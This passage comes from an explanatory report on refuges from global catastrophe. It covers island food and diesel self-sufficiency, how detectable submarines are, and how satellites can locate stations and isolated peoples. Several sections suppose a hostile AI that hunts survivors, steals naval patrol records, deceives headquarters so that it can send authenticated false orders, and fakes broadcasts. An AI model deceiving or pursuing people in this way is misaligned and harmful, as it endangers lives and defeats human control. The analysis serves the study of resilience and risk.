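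Later COVID-19 data support the general idea. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents, reports 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands generally had weaker health security. Countries and regions that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Longer border closures were associated with fewer deaths on islands but not on the mainland. Boyd co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent check on the ranking. Cargo ships also kept arriving throughout the pandemic. New Zealand shut out travellers but kept importing fuel and medicine, and those imports might not be possible in a worse pandemic.

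Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight‐reducing catastrophes*, turned to food. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. For each of 38 island nations they took the food energy it normally produces per person and reduced it by the loss of yield that a climate and crop model predicted. New Zealand normally produces 9,569 kilocalories per person per day. With a loss of about 58 per cent:

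$$9{,}569 \times (1 - 0.58) \approx 4{,}000$$

A country passed if it still produced 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. The figures below are for the most severe case, with 150 million tonnes of soot. They come from a summary that Boyd and Wilson based on their preprint, and some changed in the published paper.

| Island nation | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | In severe nuclear winter |
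|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 1,948 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 |

Only the first five passed. Boyd and Wilson then compared countries on 13 factors, including energy, manufacturing, political stability and health security, and Australia, New Zealand and Iceland again took the top three places. The severe case assumes 150 million tonnes of soot, which may well be too much. One estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is 30 million tonnes.

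The calculation also assumes that farmers still have fuel, fertiliser and working machines, and that people can eat what the country normally exports. In New Zealand that is mostly milk. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* concludes that the country's frost-resistant crops, at current output, could not feed everyone after a nuclear war. The rest of the food would have to come from animals on frost-hardy grass, from greenhouses, or from planting far more wheat. *The Cost of Self‐Sufficiency* finds that New Zealand has enough land to cover its modest shortages of cereals, legumes, nuts and seeds, and that processing, storage and distribution are more likely obstacles.

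### New Zealand without tankers

New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports almost all its liquid fuel. *Fuel stock and shipping updates*, published by the energy ministry (MBIE), reports that the country had enough diesel for 25.7 days' use on 8 November 2026. Tankers on their way held slightly more, but they might never arrive after a catastrophe. The 25.7 days' supply includes fuel at Marsden Point, where the government controls a reserve with room for about nine days' use, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand extends strategic diesel reserve to August 2027* (2026).

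How long the stock would last depends almost entirely on who gets it. Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, worked out the least diesel that could feed the country. New Zealanders eat 16.2 trillion kilojoules of food a year. Wheat contains 14,000 kilojoules per kilogram, and a hectare yields 9,900 kg, so the area they would need is

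$$\frac{16.2 \times 10^{12}}{14{,}000 \times 9{,}900} \approx 117{,}000\ \text{hectares}$$

That is 2.7 times the area now under wheat. Farming it at 43 litres of diesel a hectare and trucking the crop a short distance to the mills takes 5.4 million litres a year. The country uses nearly twice that on an ordinary day. The table applies these figures to the November stock of about 260 million litres.

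| Use of the diesel | Stock lasts |
|---|---|
| Normal national use | 26 days |
| Dairy farming for the whole population, severe nuclear winter, long truck journeys | 2.4 years |
| Dairy farming, normal climate, short journeys | 6.7 years |
| Potatoes, normal climate, short journeys | 21 years |
| Wheat, normal climate, short journeys | 48 years |

The longer periods are theoretical, because diesel usually keeps for only 6 to 24 months. They also assume that none goes to ambulances, water pumps or carrying flour to the shops. Boyd and Wilson (2026), in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, estimate that diesel would last about 160 days if it were severely rationed and used only for essential services. An economist interviewed by RNZ (2026), New Zealand's public broadcaster, expected it to last roughly a month even with rationing. If a government kept diesel for farms from the first week, farmers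 could probably bring in at least one harvest, but the diesel might be gone if it waited a month.

Diesel made from canola oil could replace New Zealand's imported fuel. Boyd and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 hectares of canola would fuel the wheat farms and the canola farms themselves. Farmers were growing about 710 hectares in 2020. One existing plant already presses roughly enough canola oil, but for food. Turning the oil into diesel requires more equipment and chemicals, and New Zealand makes almost no biofuel.

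War with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, but this tested New Zealand only mildly because fuel kept arriving from Asian refineries. Xinhua's *New Zealand petrol, diesel prices up for 3rd consecutive month* (2026) reports that diesel prices rose by 73.6 per cent between February and October. MBIE's *Fuel supply disruption response* describes supply as stable, with the country still in the first phase of its emergency plan. Fertiliser is exposed to the same conflict. The foreign ministry's *Trade and economic implications of the Iran conflict* reports that 22 per cent of New Zealand's fertiliser imports come from the Gulf.

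Australia, the top-ranked refuge, has a similar weakness. It produces more than three times the energy it uses, but much of that is coal and gas, which tractors cannot burn. Xinhua's *Australia's diesel stocks rise to 34 days amid global supply disruptions* (2026) gives the country's diesel stock at the end of October. Iceland gets its electricity and most of its heat from hydropower and geothermal energy, but it imports all its oil. Much of the food it produces is fish, so its score in the nuclear-winter study depends on fuel for boats. Iceland's transport ministry has found that growing canola to fuel the country's ships could be feasible.

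### Survival without modern technology

Few of these shortages would kill everyone on a large, fertile island, but they could end its industry. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2020 that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't survive with most of its technology intact. Turchin and Green expected it to maintain roughly mid-20th-century technology on its own. Boyd and Wilson are more pessimistic, and think their own early work on refuges may have underestimated the importance of trade.

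In one scenario, New Zealand declines slowly as refined fuel runs down, parts that nobody in the country can make wear out, and trust between people weakens. Each loss makes the next repair harder. The country could settle at the level of 18th-century farming, with no digital technology and no industry. The scenario comes with no estimate of its probability. New Zealand has mechanics, sawmills, a steelworks and a great many vehicles to strip for parts, so the decline might stop well above that level. But its power stations and hospitals need components that it has never made.

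Poorer islands would have less industry to lose. Jehn and colleagues note that Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands grow ample food and could keep up traditional ways of life after a catastrophe, but lack the manufacturing to sustain an industrial society. Many villages there already feed themselves from gardens and the sea. The islanders may be as likely to survive as New Zealanders, though much less likely to keep a power grid running.

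### Turchin and Green's fifteen islands

Turchin and Green want a refuge island to be several thousand kilometres from large settlements, preferably unreachable by air, and home to 100 to 1,000 people. It should have fertile land, fresh water, energy, a harbour, stable geology and a mountain at least 1 km high for protection from tsunamis. It should be defensible, and its laws should allow building.

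Their table of 15 promising islands differs a good deal from this list. It includes Japan, with 126 million people, and Guam, with a large American military base. It omits Tristan da Cunha, which has the right population, no airport and a peak of over 2,000 metres, though its volcano is active.

The column headed "Self-sustaining?" is the least reliable part. Eleven islands get a plain yes:

- Spitsbergen, in the Norwegian Arctic, imports nearly all its food. Turchin and Green point to its coal, but the last Norwegian mine there closed in 2025 and the main town's power station had already switched to diesel.
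- Ellesmere, in Arctic Canada, gets a yes beside a comment that even Inuit do not live there constantly. In fact it has a permanent Inuit village, which relies on both hunting and deliveries.
- Guam imports around 90 per cent of its food.
- Japan produces less than two-fifths of the food energy it consumes, and most of its fuel comes from abroad.
- Simushir, a volcanic island in the Russian Far East, has no inhabitants to sustain.

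The column is easier to defend as a guess at whether an island could support some number of people with the right skills. By that standard, the "yes" for Easter Island is justified, because a few thousand people once lived there without trade, though its present population of about 8,000 eats largely imported food. The "possibly" for Pitcairn also seems fair. Turchin and Green say the island has sustained a small population for 200 years, but they overlook 1856, when all 194 islanders moved to Norfolk Island because they feared running out of land. Some families later went back.

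### Pandemics, nuclear war and pursuit

A virus or soot cloud would behave the same way whether it came from a government, an accident or an AI. The evidence on border closure and southern harvests therefore applies, with some changes, to many limited AI disasters.

Quarantines like those of 1918 would fail against a pathogen that spread silently for 100 days. To be safe, an island would have to hold every arrival for longer than that, or admit nobody, and start before anyone knew of the danger. Two or three ships might reach Tristan in those 100 days. Kerguelen might have one visit or none, depending on the season. North Sentinel would escape unless somebody landed illegally.

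The nuclear-winter ranking assumes that warheads fall mainly on the nuclear powers and their allies. An AI might choose different targets, and Jehn and colleagues warn that Australia's alliance with the United States already puts it at some risk. An AI could also attack an island through its computer networks. Boyd and Wilson use the share of people online as a measure of resilience, which makes sense after a volcanic eruption, but that connectivity could be a weakness against an AI. Jehn and colleagues note that Ukrainian engineers returned the electricity grid to manual control after Russian cyberattacks. Newer grids are often harder to run by hand.

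None of this research covers an enemy that comes looking for people. Like some of the tournament's forecasters, Turchin and Green think a hostile AI might not bother to look, but that is a guess about its motives. Isolated islands have fared badly when people with better weapons had a reason to go there. In 1835 about 900 Māori from two mainland tribes sailed to the Chathams with guns, after hearing from sailors that the islands had plenty of food and that the people there did not fight. They killed around 300 Moriori and enslaved the rest. Of about 1,700 Moriori, about 100 were left by the 1860s. Slave raiders from Peru took some 1,500 people from Easter Island in 1862 and 1863, and the few who returned brought smallpox. By 1877 the island had 111 inhabitants.

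## Whether submarines could be found

A submarine on patrol is much harder to find than an island, because most of the signals that reveal people on land do not travel far through salt water.

Seawater conducts electricity, which drains energy from radio waves. The depth at which a wave has faded to 37 per cent of its strength is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi f \mu \sigma}}$$

where $f$ is the wave's frequency, $\mu$ is the magnetic permeability of water and $\sigma$ is its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre. At 1 gigahertz, near the low end of what radar satellites use, that depth is 8 millimetres. At 20 kilohertz, which navies use to send orders to submarines, it is 1.8 metres. Radar therefore shows only the surface. Light gets further, but even in the clearest ocean, blue light loses about 2 per cent of its strength with every metre. Sound can cross hundreds of kilometres of deep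 water, so navies have mostly hunted submarines by listening.

### Sound

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's pumps, gears and propellers. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of how far away American equipment could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250 km passage between Japanese islands. The calculated range for a microphone array towed behind a ship was 1 to 6 km for a slow submarine and up to 49 km for a fast one. For a long array on the seabed, it was 5 to 63 km for a slow submarine and 50 to 90 km for a fast one.

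Those are calculations, and American missile submarines are probably quieter than Chinese ones. The best public demonstration of how quiet submarines have become is the accidental collision of two ballistic missile submarines, the British HMS Vanguard and the French Le Triomphant, in the Atlantic in 2009.

Whether a submarine can be heard depends as much on background noise as on the submarine itself. In the deep South China Sea, this noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Much of the low-frequency noise comes from ships. A catastrophe that stopped world trade would therefore make the sea quieter and submarines easier to hear, but nobody has published an estimate of how much easier.

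Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a boat that makes no noise. Stefanick gives a range of 3.5 to 5 km for one type in the Yellow Sea, though lower frequencies can reach further. The crew can hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect them, which gives them time to leave. But if one loud transmitter works with a field of silent receivers placed elsewhere, the crew can tell where the sound comes from without knowing where it is safe to go.

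### Magnetism, wakes and reactors

A submarine contains thousands of tonnes of steel, which distorts the Earth's magnetic field nearby. The distortion shrinks with the cube of distance. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, estimates the greatest possible range as

$$d = \left(\frac{\mu_0\, m}{2\pi B_{\min}}\right)^{1/3}$$

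Here $m$ is the strength of the submarine's magnetism, $B_{\min}$ is the smallest change the detector can register, and $\mu_0$ is a physical constant. The cube root protects the submarine because a detector ten times as sensitive reaches only 2.2 times as far.

Coy estimates that a magnetic detector as sensitive as those in hospital brain scanners could detect a submarine from about 10 km away. On an aircraft, however, fluctuations in the Earth's magnetic field and the aircraft's own magnetic parts add noise. In one airborne experiment, about 0.01 nanotesla of noise remained after filtering, which would reduce the range to under 3 km. That range has to cover both the aircraft's height and the submarine's depth. The maker of a detector for US Navy helicopters claims a range of 1.2 km.

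Newer instruments have attracted bolder claims. The Quantum Insider's *China Tests Drone-Mounted Quantum Sensor That Could Reshape Submarine Detection* (2025) describes a Chinese trial in which a sensor carried by a drone gave consistent readings over repeated runs, which shows that the instrument works. The article infers how it would perform against a submarine from what similar systems can do, and concludes that the drone would probably have to pass within several hundred metres. Rand (2023), in *Here and Not*, a doctoral thesis on quantum sensing and nuclear deterrence, expects gradual gains. Some navies already use quantum magnetometers, including the one on the American helicopters.

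A moving submarine also leaves a wake, which stirs layers of warmer and colder water and may eventually disturb the surface. American and Soviet scientists began looking for these traces in satellite radar images in the 1970s. Stefanick quotes a Chinese simulation in which the chance of seeing a trace fell "dramatically" if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. He finds no public evidence that radar can reliably detect a missile submarine in those conditions. 19FortyFive's *China’s Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare* reports a Chinese claim that sensors could follow the faint magnetic trace of a wake, and treats it as unproven. A crew that only wanted to survive could move at walking pace and leave hardly any wake.

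A nuclear submarine could not easily hide its reactor, which gives off antineutrinos, particles that pass almost unimpeded through steel, water and rock. They pass through detectors just as easily, so a detector has to be enormous. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculated that a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would detect a submarine running its reactor at 100 megawatts about half the time in the worst case, with a false-alarm probability of 0.55 per cent. Three detectors in a line would do much better. But in the wide gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, even 80 detectors would give a weaker signal than the single one at Gibraltar. A neutrino laboratory in southern China with one detector of this size took about ten years to build.

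Seabed sensors of every kind work best in narrow passages. An AI that took over existing arrays could watch some straits, but a submarine already in the open ocean when the catastrophe began would not need to pass through one.

### The dispute over transparent oceans

In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University (2020) gave an 80 per cent chance that the oceans would become transparent by the 2050s, meaning that sensors could detect large objects such as submarines in the water. They imagined a dense network of satellites, drones and seabed instruments that would measure sound, magnetism, heat, chemistry and biology, with computers comparing the results against a detailed model of the ocean.

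The figure of 80 per cent came from combined judgements rather than detection ranges. The team listed ten issues, such as batteries, underwater communication and computing, and started each at even odds. They then judged how strongly progress on one would drive another, almost always choosing 75 or 90 per cent, and added opinions drawn from 16 publications. Software built for intelligence analysts combined these numbers. The result fell to 71 per cent without the advantage of favourable geography and rose to 88 per cent if submarines got no better at hiding.

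Nine of the ten issues pushed the answer towards transparency, and only one, progress in concealment, pushed against it. Some of the evidence is also only distantly related to submarines. One of the 16 publications is a survey of sharks from traces of DNA in seawater. The team rated it highly reliable and took it to mean that new sensors would very likely detect the next generation of stealthy submarines. Bradbury and colleagues acknowledged relying on expert judgement and warned against reading false precision into their numbers. Their result is best taken as a record of how optimistic a group of scientists felt about sensors. According to the report's foreword, the naval historian Norman Friedman, writing for the same project, had expected submarines to become less vulnerable.

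The study also mentions a Chinese programme to find submarines 500 metres down with lasers on satellites. At a loss of 2 per cent per metre, which assumes the clearest water, a beam going down 500 metres and back would keep about two billionths of its strength, even without clouds. Clouds usually cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

Sceptics focus on the difference between detecting a submarine once and tracking it from day to day. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that cheap sea drones have short detection ranges, so a navy would need huge numbers of them to cover even a small area. Underwater gliders powered by differences in water temperature can stay at sea for very long periods but are too slow to follow a submarine.

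Stefanick adds the problem of false alarms. Searching a noisy ocean means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is real. A system that is too cautious misses submarines, while one that is too sensitive joins stray signals into tracks of submarines that do not exist. Beyond a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power. This is the sceptics' most important point about AI, because even a very intelligent system cannot recover information that its sensors never collected.

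AI can make better use of the data that sensors collect. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick notes that neural networks, like older methods, do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. Neural networks could also help submarines by generating convincing decoy sounds.

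Others expect change much sooner. Asia Times reports that the engineer David Stupples forecasts the oceans could be transparent by the mid-2030s, as AI learns to predict where submarines will go. It also describes Chinese articles claiming that a combined detection system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence institute, replied that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. The Guardian suggested in 2025 that only parts of the ocean might become transparent, which fits the physics better than either extreme.

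The underwater drones needed for such a search are still immature. Ifri (2026), a French institute of international relations, says the move from automated to truly autonomous drones is at an early stage. A large Chinese design that Stefanick discusses could, on paper, travel about 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour, which amounts to less than two weeks at sea.

Given present technology, the sceptics have the better case. But they are assessing whether navies could find submarines, and a hostile AI would differ from a navy in two ways.

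First, the hunter might face no opposition. Much of Stefanick's argument depends on the submarine's own side jamming sensors, laying decoys and hunting the hunters. If friendly forces find a hunter at a rate $a$ and the hunter finds the submarine at a rate $b$, the chance that the hunter is found first is $a/(a+b)$. If the catastrophe has destroyed the navy ashore, $a$ is close to zero. Russian and Chinese boats would lose the most protection, because they patrol in "bastions", seas near home that their ships and aircraft defend.

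Second, cost might stop mattering. Stefanick calculates that following submarines across 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 drones, spaced 10 km apart so that they could pass a target from one to the next. He reasonably calls this impractical, but the robot economy imagined in *AI 2027* could build that many in a few days. An AI that depended on existing factories, and on warships that need human crews, would face much the same limits as a navy.

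### How large a search would have to be

A standard formula gives the chance of finding one submarine by random search:

$$P = 1 - e^{-nWvt/A}$$

Here $n$ is the number of sensors, $v$ their speed, $t$ the time they search and $A$ the area. $W$ is the sweep width, meaning how wide a strip each moving sensor effectively searches. Together the sensors sweep an area of $nWvt$. If the submarine stayed still and no strips overlapped, the sensors would be certain to find it once that area equalled $A$. A moving submarine can enter water they have already searched, so the probability of finding it rises ever more slowly and never reaches 100 per cent.

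Take 100 drones moving at 10 km an hour for 90 days, or 2,160 hours, through 40 million square kilometres. Give each a sweep width of 2 km, which means it detects anything within a kilometre on either side. These inputs are illustrative. The range is roughly what a magnetic detector might manage, and the area is about a ninth of the world's ocean. Then

$$\frac{nWvt}{A} = \frac{100 \times 2 \times 10 \times 2{,}160}{40{,}000{,}000} = 0.108$$

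and $P$ is about 10 per cent. With 1,000 drones it is about 66 per cent. The table shows how much depends on the sweep width.

| Sweep width | 100 drones | 1,000 drones | 10,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | 3% | 24% | 93% |
| 2 km | 10% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 10 km | 42% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 20 km | 66% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For a refuge, it matters whether any boat escapes. Suppose a dozen are at sea in the same 40 million square kilometres, and finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another. A thousand drones with a 2 km sweep width would find about eight in 90 days, with a chance of under 1 per cent of finding all 12. If the search lasted 217 days, as long as HMS Vengeance's patrol, each boat would have a 93 per cent chance of being found, and the chance of finding all 12 would be about 40 per cent.

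The chance of finding a submarine depends just as much on the size of the search area. Stefanick estimates that Russia's and China's bastions each cover about 3 million square kilometres. In an area that size, 100 drones with a 2 km sweep width would have a 76 per cent chance of finding a given boat in 90 days, compared with 10 per cent in the larger area.

He also works through an example in which ten crewed attack submarines, the kind that hunt other ships, look for five missile boats. Two search each patrol region of 600,000 square kilometres, with a sweep width of 20 km. They need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding any given boat, and their chance of finding all five in that time is only 77 per cent. The assumptions favour the hunters, who know the regions, make no mistakes and meet no resistance.

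The formula leaves out several things that would help the submarine. If each drone met a false alarm every ten hours and spent five hours checking it, the search would run at two-thirds speed, and the 66 per cent in the example would drop to 51. A crew that heard active sonar could move away. A drone with the endurance of the Chinese design would also have to refuel about seven times in 90 days, perhaps thousands of kilometres from land.

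A missile submarine could also escape after a drone found it. It can travel at around 20 knots (37 km an hour), so it could outrun a slow drone that tried to follow it, though it would be much noisier at that speed. With 1,000 drones spread over 40 million square kilometres, the next nearest would typically be about 100 km away. An armed drone could attack the submarine instead of following it.

Prior knowledge of a submarine's whereabouts would make it easier to find. If the AI could narrow the search area from 40 million square kilometres to 1 million, 100 drones would find the boat with a probability of about 99 per cent. This would have the same effect as using 40 times as many drones, and the necessary information might be held in a filing system ashore.

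### Ports and records

Submarines leave for patrol in public view, as Nukewatch's log of British departures shows. Stefanick says navies must assume that satellites can see any submarine in port or on the surface. With access to old satellite images, an AI could probably work out which submarines were at sea and roughly when each had left.

Ten days after diving, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in a circle of 15 million square kilometres, so knowing when it left is most useful to a hunter already waiting outside the port. American attack submarines waited for Soviet missile submarines this way during the Cold War, and one American admiral recalled that he could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". Today's submarines are quieter and harder to follow, and navies check whether anything is trailing them as they leave port. Stefanick thinks it very unlikely that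 anyone could attach a tracking beacon to a hull, because navies guard their submarines closely in port.

Naval records are a more serious weakness. Few people, even among the crew, know a submarine's exact position, but someone ashore has to plan patrol areas so that friendly submarines do not collide. Navies also keep recordings of their submarines' sounds, which Black and Kaushal think a detection system would need. An AI that stole the patrol plans and the recordings would have a smaller area to search and a better idea of what to listen for. A captain who suspected the theft could leave the assigned area, but might then meet another submarine or miss help sent to the agreed place.

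### Orders that might be false

A submarine can receive orders without revealing itself. Very-low-frequency radio reaches an antenna several metres under water, so the boat can stay below and trail a long wire or a buoy near the surface. Replying is dangerous because, as Stefanick notes, commercial satellites can already pinpoint radio transmissions. A single message from the crew could give away a position that would otherwise take months to find.

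A hostile AI that could not find a submarine might try to make it transmit, surface or come home. Navies authenticate their orders with codes, which should stop an outsider with a powerful transmitter from sending false ones. The codes are less useful if the AI controls the headquarters that holds them or has deceived the people who work there, because the orders would then pass every check the crew could make.

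Britain has a procedure for a submarine commander who hears nothing from home. Each new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the four missile submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. The reported options include firing the missiles, holding fire, leaving the decision to the commander, and joining an ally such as the United States or Australia. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one test of whether Britain still exists is whether BBC Radio 4 is on the air.

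The letters' great advantage against an AI is that nobody can alter them by radio. The test for opening them is less reliable, because its designers had a nuclear attack in mind, after which silence would mean that the government was probably dead. An AI could cut the transmitters while ministers were still alive, or keep a convincing imitation of Radio 4 running after they had died. The letters also cover what to do with the missiles but say little about how to keep 140 people alive. For a refuge, the most useful instruction may be to go to Australia, since Boyd and Wilson ranked Australia first among island nations.

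A crew would be safest listening for as long as possible and comparing sources that an AI would find hard to control all at once, such as amateur radio operators and small foreign stations. That might reveal a clumsy deception, but the captain still could not be sure that an order to return home was genuine, because a surviving government might well send one and so would an AI that wanted to sink the submarine.

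### Coming up for food

An ordinary armed submarine would run out of food and have to surface within seven or eight months at most, whatever the crew decided about its orders. Surfacing might do no harm in a limited AI disaster, since nobody would be watching. But an AI that still controlled satellites could find a surfaced submarine much more easily than a submerged one. Stefanick says existing satellites can revisit most areas of the sea every few hours, and radar can detect a surfaced submarine at night and through cloud.

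Collecting food could keep a submarine on the surface for more than a day. Six months of rice for 140 people, at 0.6 kg each a day, weighs about 15 tonnes. A missile submarine needs about 12 metres of water to float in, so away from a deep harbour the crew would have to anchor offshore and ferry the sacks out. An inflatable boat carrying half a tonne would need about 30 trips. At one trip an hour, satellites passing every three hours would fly over the submarine about ten times, and could detect it each time. The crew could dive between trips, but then the work would take several days, close to a coast where the AI might have other sensors. Any islanders who helped would also be visible.

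A sighting would not be fatal if nothing armed was nearby. If the nearest drones were six hours away, a submarine that dived at once and left at 5 knots could be up to 55 km from the spot when they arrived. The drones would have to search a circle of about 10,000 square kilometres, which is one four-thousandth of the area in the earlier example.

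## How visible stations, islands and mines are

A hostile AI could look up the location of the South Pole station. COMNAP's *Antarctic Facilities Information* includes a public map of the stations that 33 national programmes run. The map shows which are open all year and, for many, provides a photograph and a webcam link. Anyone can download the coordinates, which, unlike a submarine's position, do not go out of date.

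### What the records give away

COMNAP (2017) lists the South Pole station's 16,107 square metres of roofed space, 150 beds and winter staff of 49. A separate COMNAP directory gives telephone, email and radio contacts for Antarctic stations and the national programmes' ships. The US National Science Foundation also publishes the South Pole station's fuel capacity and daily use, so an AI could estimate when the crew would run out of fuel and wait until then.

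Islands appear on nautical charts and in censuses, and Tristan da Cunha's government posts its shipping schedule online. Mines generate more public records, because operators need permits for their camps, fuel tanks and water use, and regulators publish many of the plans. Companies listed on a stock exchange also often file technical reports with maps of the tunnels.

Supply trips can reveal a place that is missing from the map. Ships of 300 gross tons or more on international voyages must broadcast their identity and position, and most large aircraft do the same. Satellites and volunteers with cheap receivers record the signals. Coverage has large gaps. Researchers at Global Fishing Watch found in 2024 that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking data. Those gaps might help a crew hide their boat, but they don't hide a station or mine whose coordinates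 are already stored on computers around the world.

### Pictures, radar, heat and radio

Satellites can add recent information to the records. The American company Vantor has ten imaging satellites, the sharpest of which have a resolution of about 30 cm. It says they can photograph the same place up to 15 times a day and send down a picture as little as 15 minutes after taking it.

Fewer satellites cover polar stations than islands at lower latitudes. European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024) explains that four of the six newest satellites stay between 45° north and 45° south. The other two cover all latitudes and pass over at about 10:30 local time, and the older satellites do the same at similar hours. The whole fleet can therefore view Tristan da Cunha and North Sentinel, while only the six satellites that cover all latitudes can view Antarctica and northern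 Canada.

Even those six do not fly directly over the South Pole. According to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, the newest ones orbit at 518 km and resolve 34 cm straight down. At that height, a satellite in this type of orbit passes over ground no closer than about 830 km to the Pole, so its camera would have to point sideways from roughly 1,000 km away. If the camera could turn that far, each pixel would cover about 0.7 by 1.5 metres, which is fine enough to show the station.

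Vantor can collect more than 3.5 million square kilometres of imagery a day at 30 cm resolution. At that rate, it could photograph the world's 149 million square kilometres of land in about six weeks if there were no clouds or darkness. Vantor (2026) plans to add a fleet with 40 cm resolution, which would let it photograph one place as often as every 15 minutes. That would allow almost continuous tracking of vehicles, but a person seen from above would fill only one or two pixels.

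Radar works at night and in bad weather. The Finnish company ICEYE sells radar images with a resolution of up to 16 cm (ICEYE, 2025). Its *Advancing sovereign intelligence from space* (2026) says the pulses also pass through smoke. The company had launched 76 satellites by July 2026, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *ICEYE launches four new satellites aboard Transporter-17* (2026), though some were for governments and not all are still working. An analyst can often pick out fresh vehicle tracks by comparing two radar passes over the same ground, but drifting snow spoils the comparison because it also changes the surface.

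Heat is harder to see, because most thermal satellites have large pixels. If a building covers only part of a pixel, its warmth blends with the ground around it:

$$\Delta T_{\text{pixel}} \approx \Delta T_{\text{building}} \times \frac{A_{\text{building}}}{A_{\text{pixel}}}$$

A well-insulated building that covers 3,000 square metres and is 5°C warmer on the outside than the snow would raise the average temperature of a 100-metre satellite pixel by 1.5°C. The American Landsat satellites have thermal pixels of about that size. In a 375-metre pixel, the size used by some fire-detecting satellites, the rise would be 0.1°C, too little to stand out from natural variation. Finer thermal cameras exist. HotSat-1, a British satellite launched in 2023, took images with 3.5-metre pixels, which would clearly show such a building, but its camera failed after about six months.

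Weather satellites photograph the whole Earth every night in pixels about 750 metres wide, and can detect a single fishing boat that uses bright lamps. Other satellites fly in small groups and locate a radio transmitter by comparing when its signal reaches each of them. People can switch off lights and transmitters, so both are easier to hide than a warm building. They can still listen to the radio, because a receiver gives off almost no signal.

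### Empty buildings and hidden people

Tristan da Cunha's village stood empty from 1961 to 1963, after a volcanic eruption. The lava had destroyed the lobster factory but left nearly all the houses standing, so a photograph from above would have shown an ordinary settlement. To know whether anyone is alive, an observer needs signs that change, such as smoke, tracks, cleared snow or freshly dug fields.

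Maps of buildings are unreliable in sparsely settled places. Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, tested seven global maps against carefully checked outlines in 135 areas. In the typical area, the best map of individual buildings contained 93 per cent of the real ones, but 28 per cent of the buildings on it had no match in the outlines. Another map contained only 45 per cent of the real buildings. The false buildings were typically small, at 58 to 72 square metres. Maps that divide the land into grid squares did worst where there were fewer than 20 buildings per square kilometre. The best map's score may be too high, because the map shares some sources with the outlines used to check it.

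Studies of isolated peoples in the Amazon are a closer test of whether satellites can find people who do not want visitors. In *Geographic Distribution of Isolated Indigenous Societies in Amazonia*, Kesler and Walker (2015) located 28 communities by looking for forest clearings, then confirmed gardens and thatched roofs in images at 50 cm resolution. The Brazilian government had already published approximate locations, and news reports of flights over the villages narrowed the search.

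Walker and Hamilton (2019), in *Machine learning with remote sensing data to locate uncontacted indigenous villages*, automated part of the work. They trained a program on 25 uncontacted and 500 contacted villages, using each clearing's size, elevation, and distance from lights and towns. In tests on villages held out of the training, it correctly identified all 25 uncontacted villages and 98 per cent of the contacted ones.

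The results were much worse when they searched new forest. The program had learned to tell one kind of village from another, but most gaps in a forest are not villages. Walker and Hamilton discarded clearings under half a hectare, most of which were landslides or fallen trees, which left 20 candidates. They could get detailed images of eight, of which five were natural, two were abandoned villages and one seemed to be inhabited.

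So one alarm in eight led to living people. The false alarms hardly matter if checking each one takes only another photograph, but an AI that had to send an aircraft each time would make seven wasted flights for every inhabited village it found. The half-hectare cutoff reduces false alarms, but it would also miss a group that cleared less land.

*Remote sensing evidence for population growth of isolated indigenous societies in Amazonia* (Walker, Flinn and colleagues, 2023) shows that how visible people are to satellites depends heavily on how they live. The largest isolated group, 500 to 1,000 people in western Brazil, has cleared 460 hectares since 2000, and satellites have detected 116 of its fires. Across the border in Peru, a village of probably fewer than 50 people cleared about 1.3 hectares a year, around 14 Landsat pixels. It then left no visible trace for five years, and it is impossible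 to tell from the images whether its people died or moved. Walker and colleagues consider the Mashco Piro, who are nomadic hunter-gatherers, nearly impossible to track by satellite.

Moving does not always hide a group for long. In 2014 an isolated group of Yanomami abandoned its village in northern Brazil, and for a year and a half no outsiders knew where the group was. Satellite fire alerts then revealed the new site, 13 km away, where the group was clearing gardens. Biologists similarly find emperor penguin colonies in satellite images by the brown stain of droppings on the sea ice, because the birds themselves are too small to see.

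### A heated station in winter

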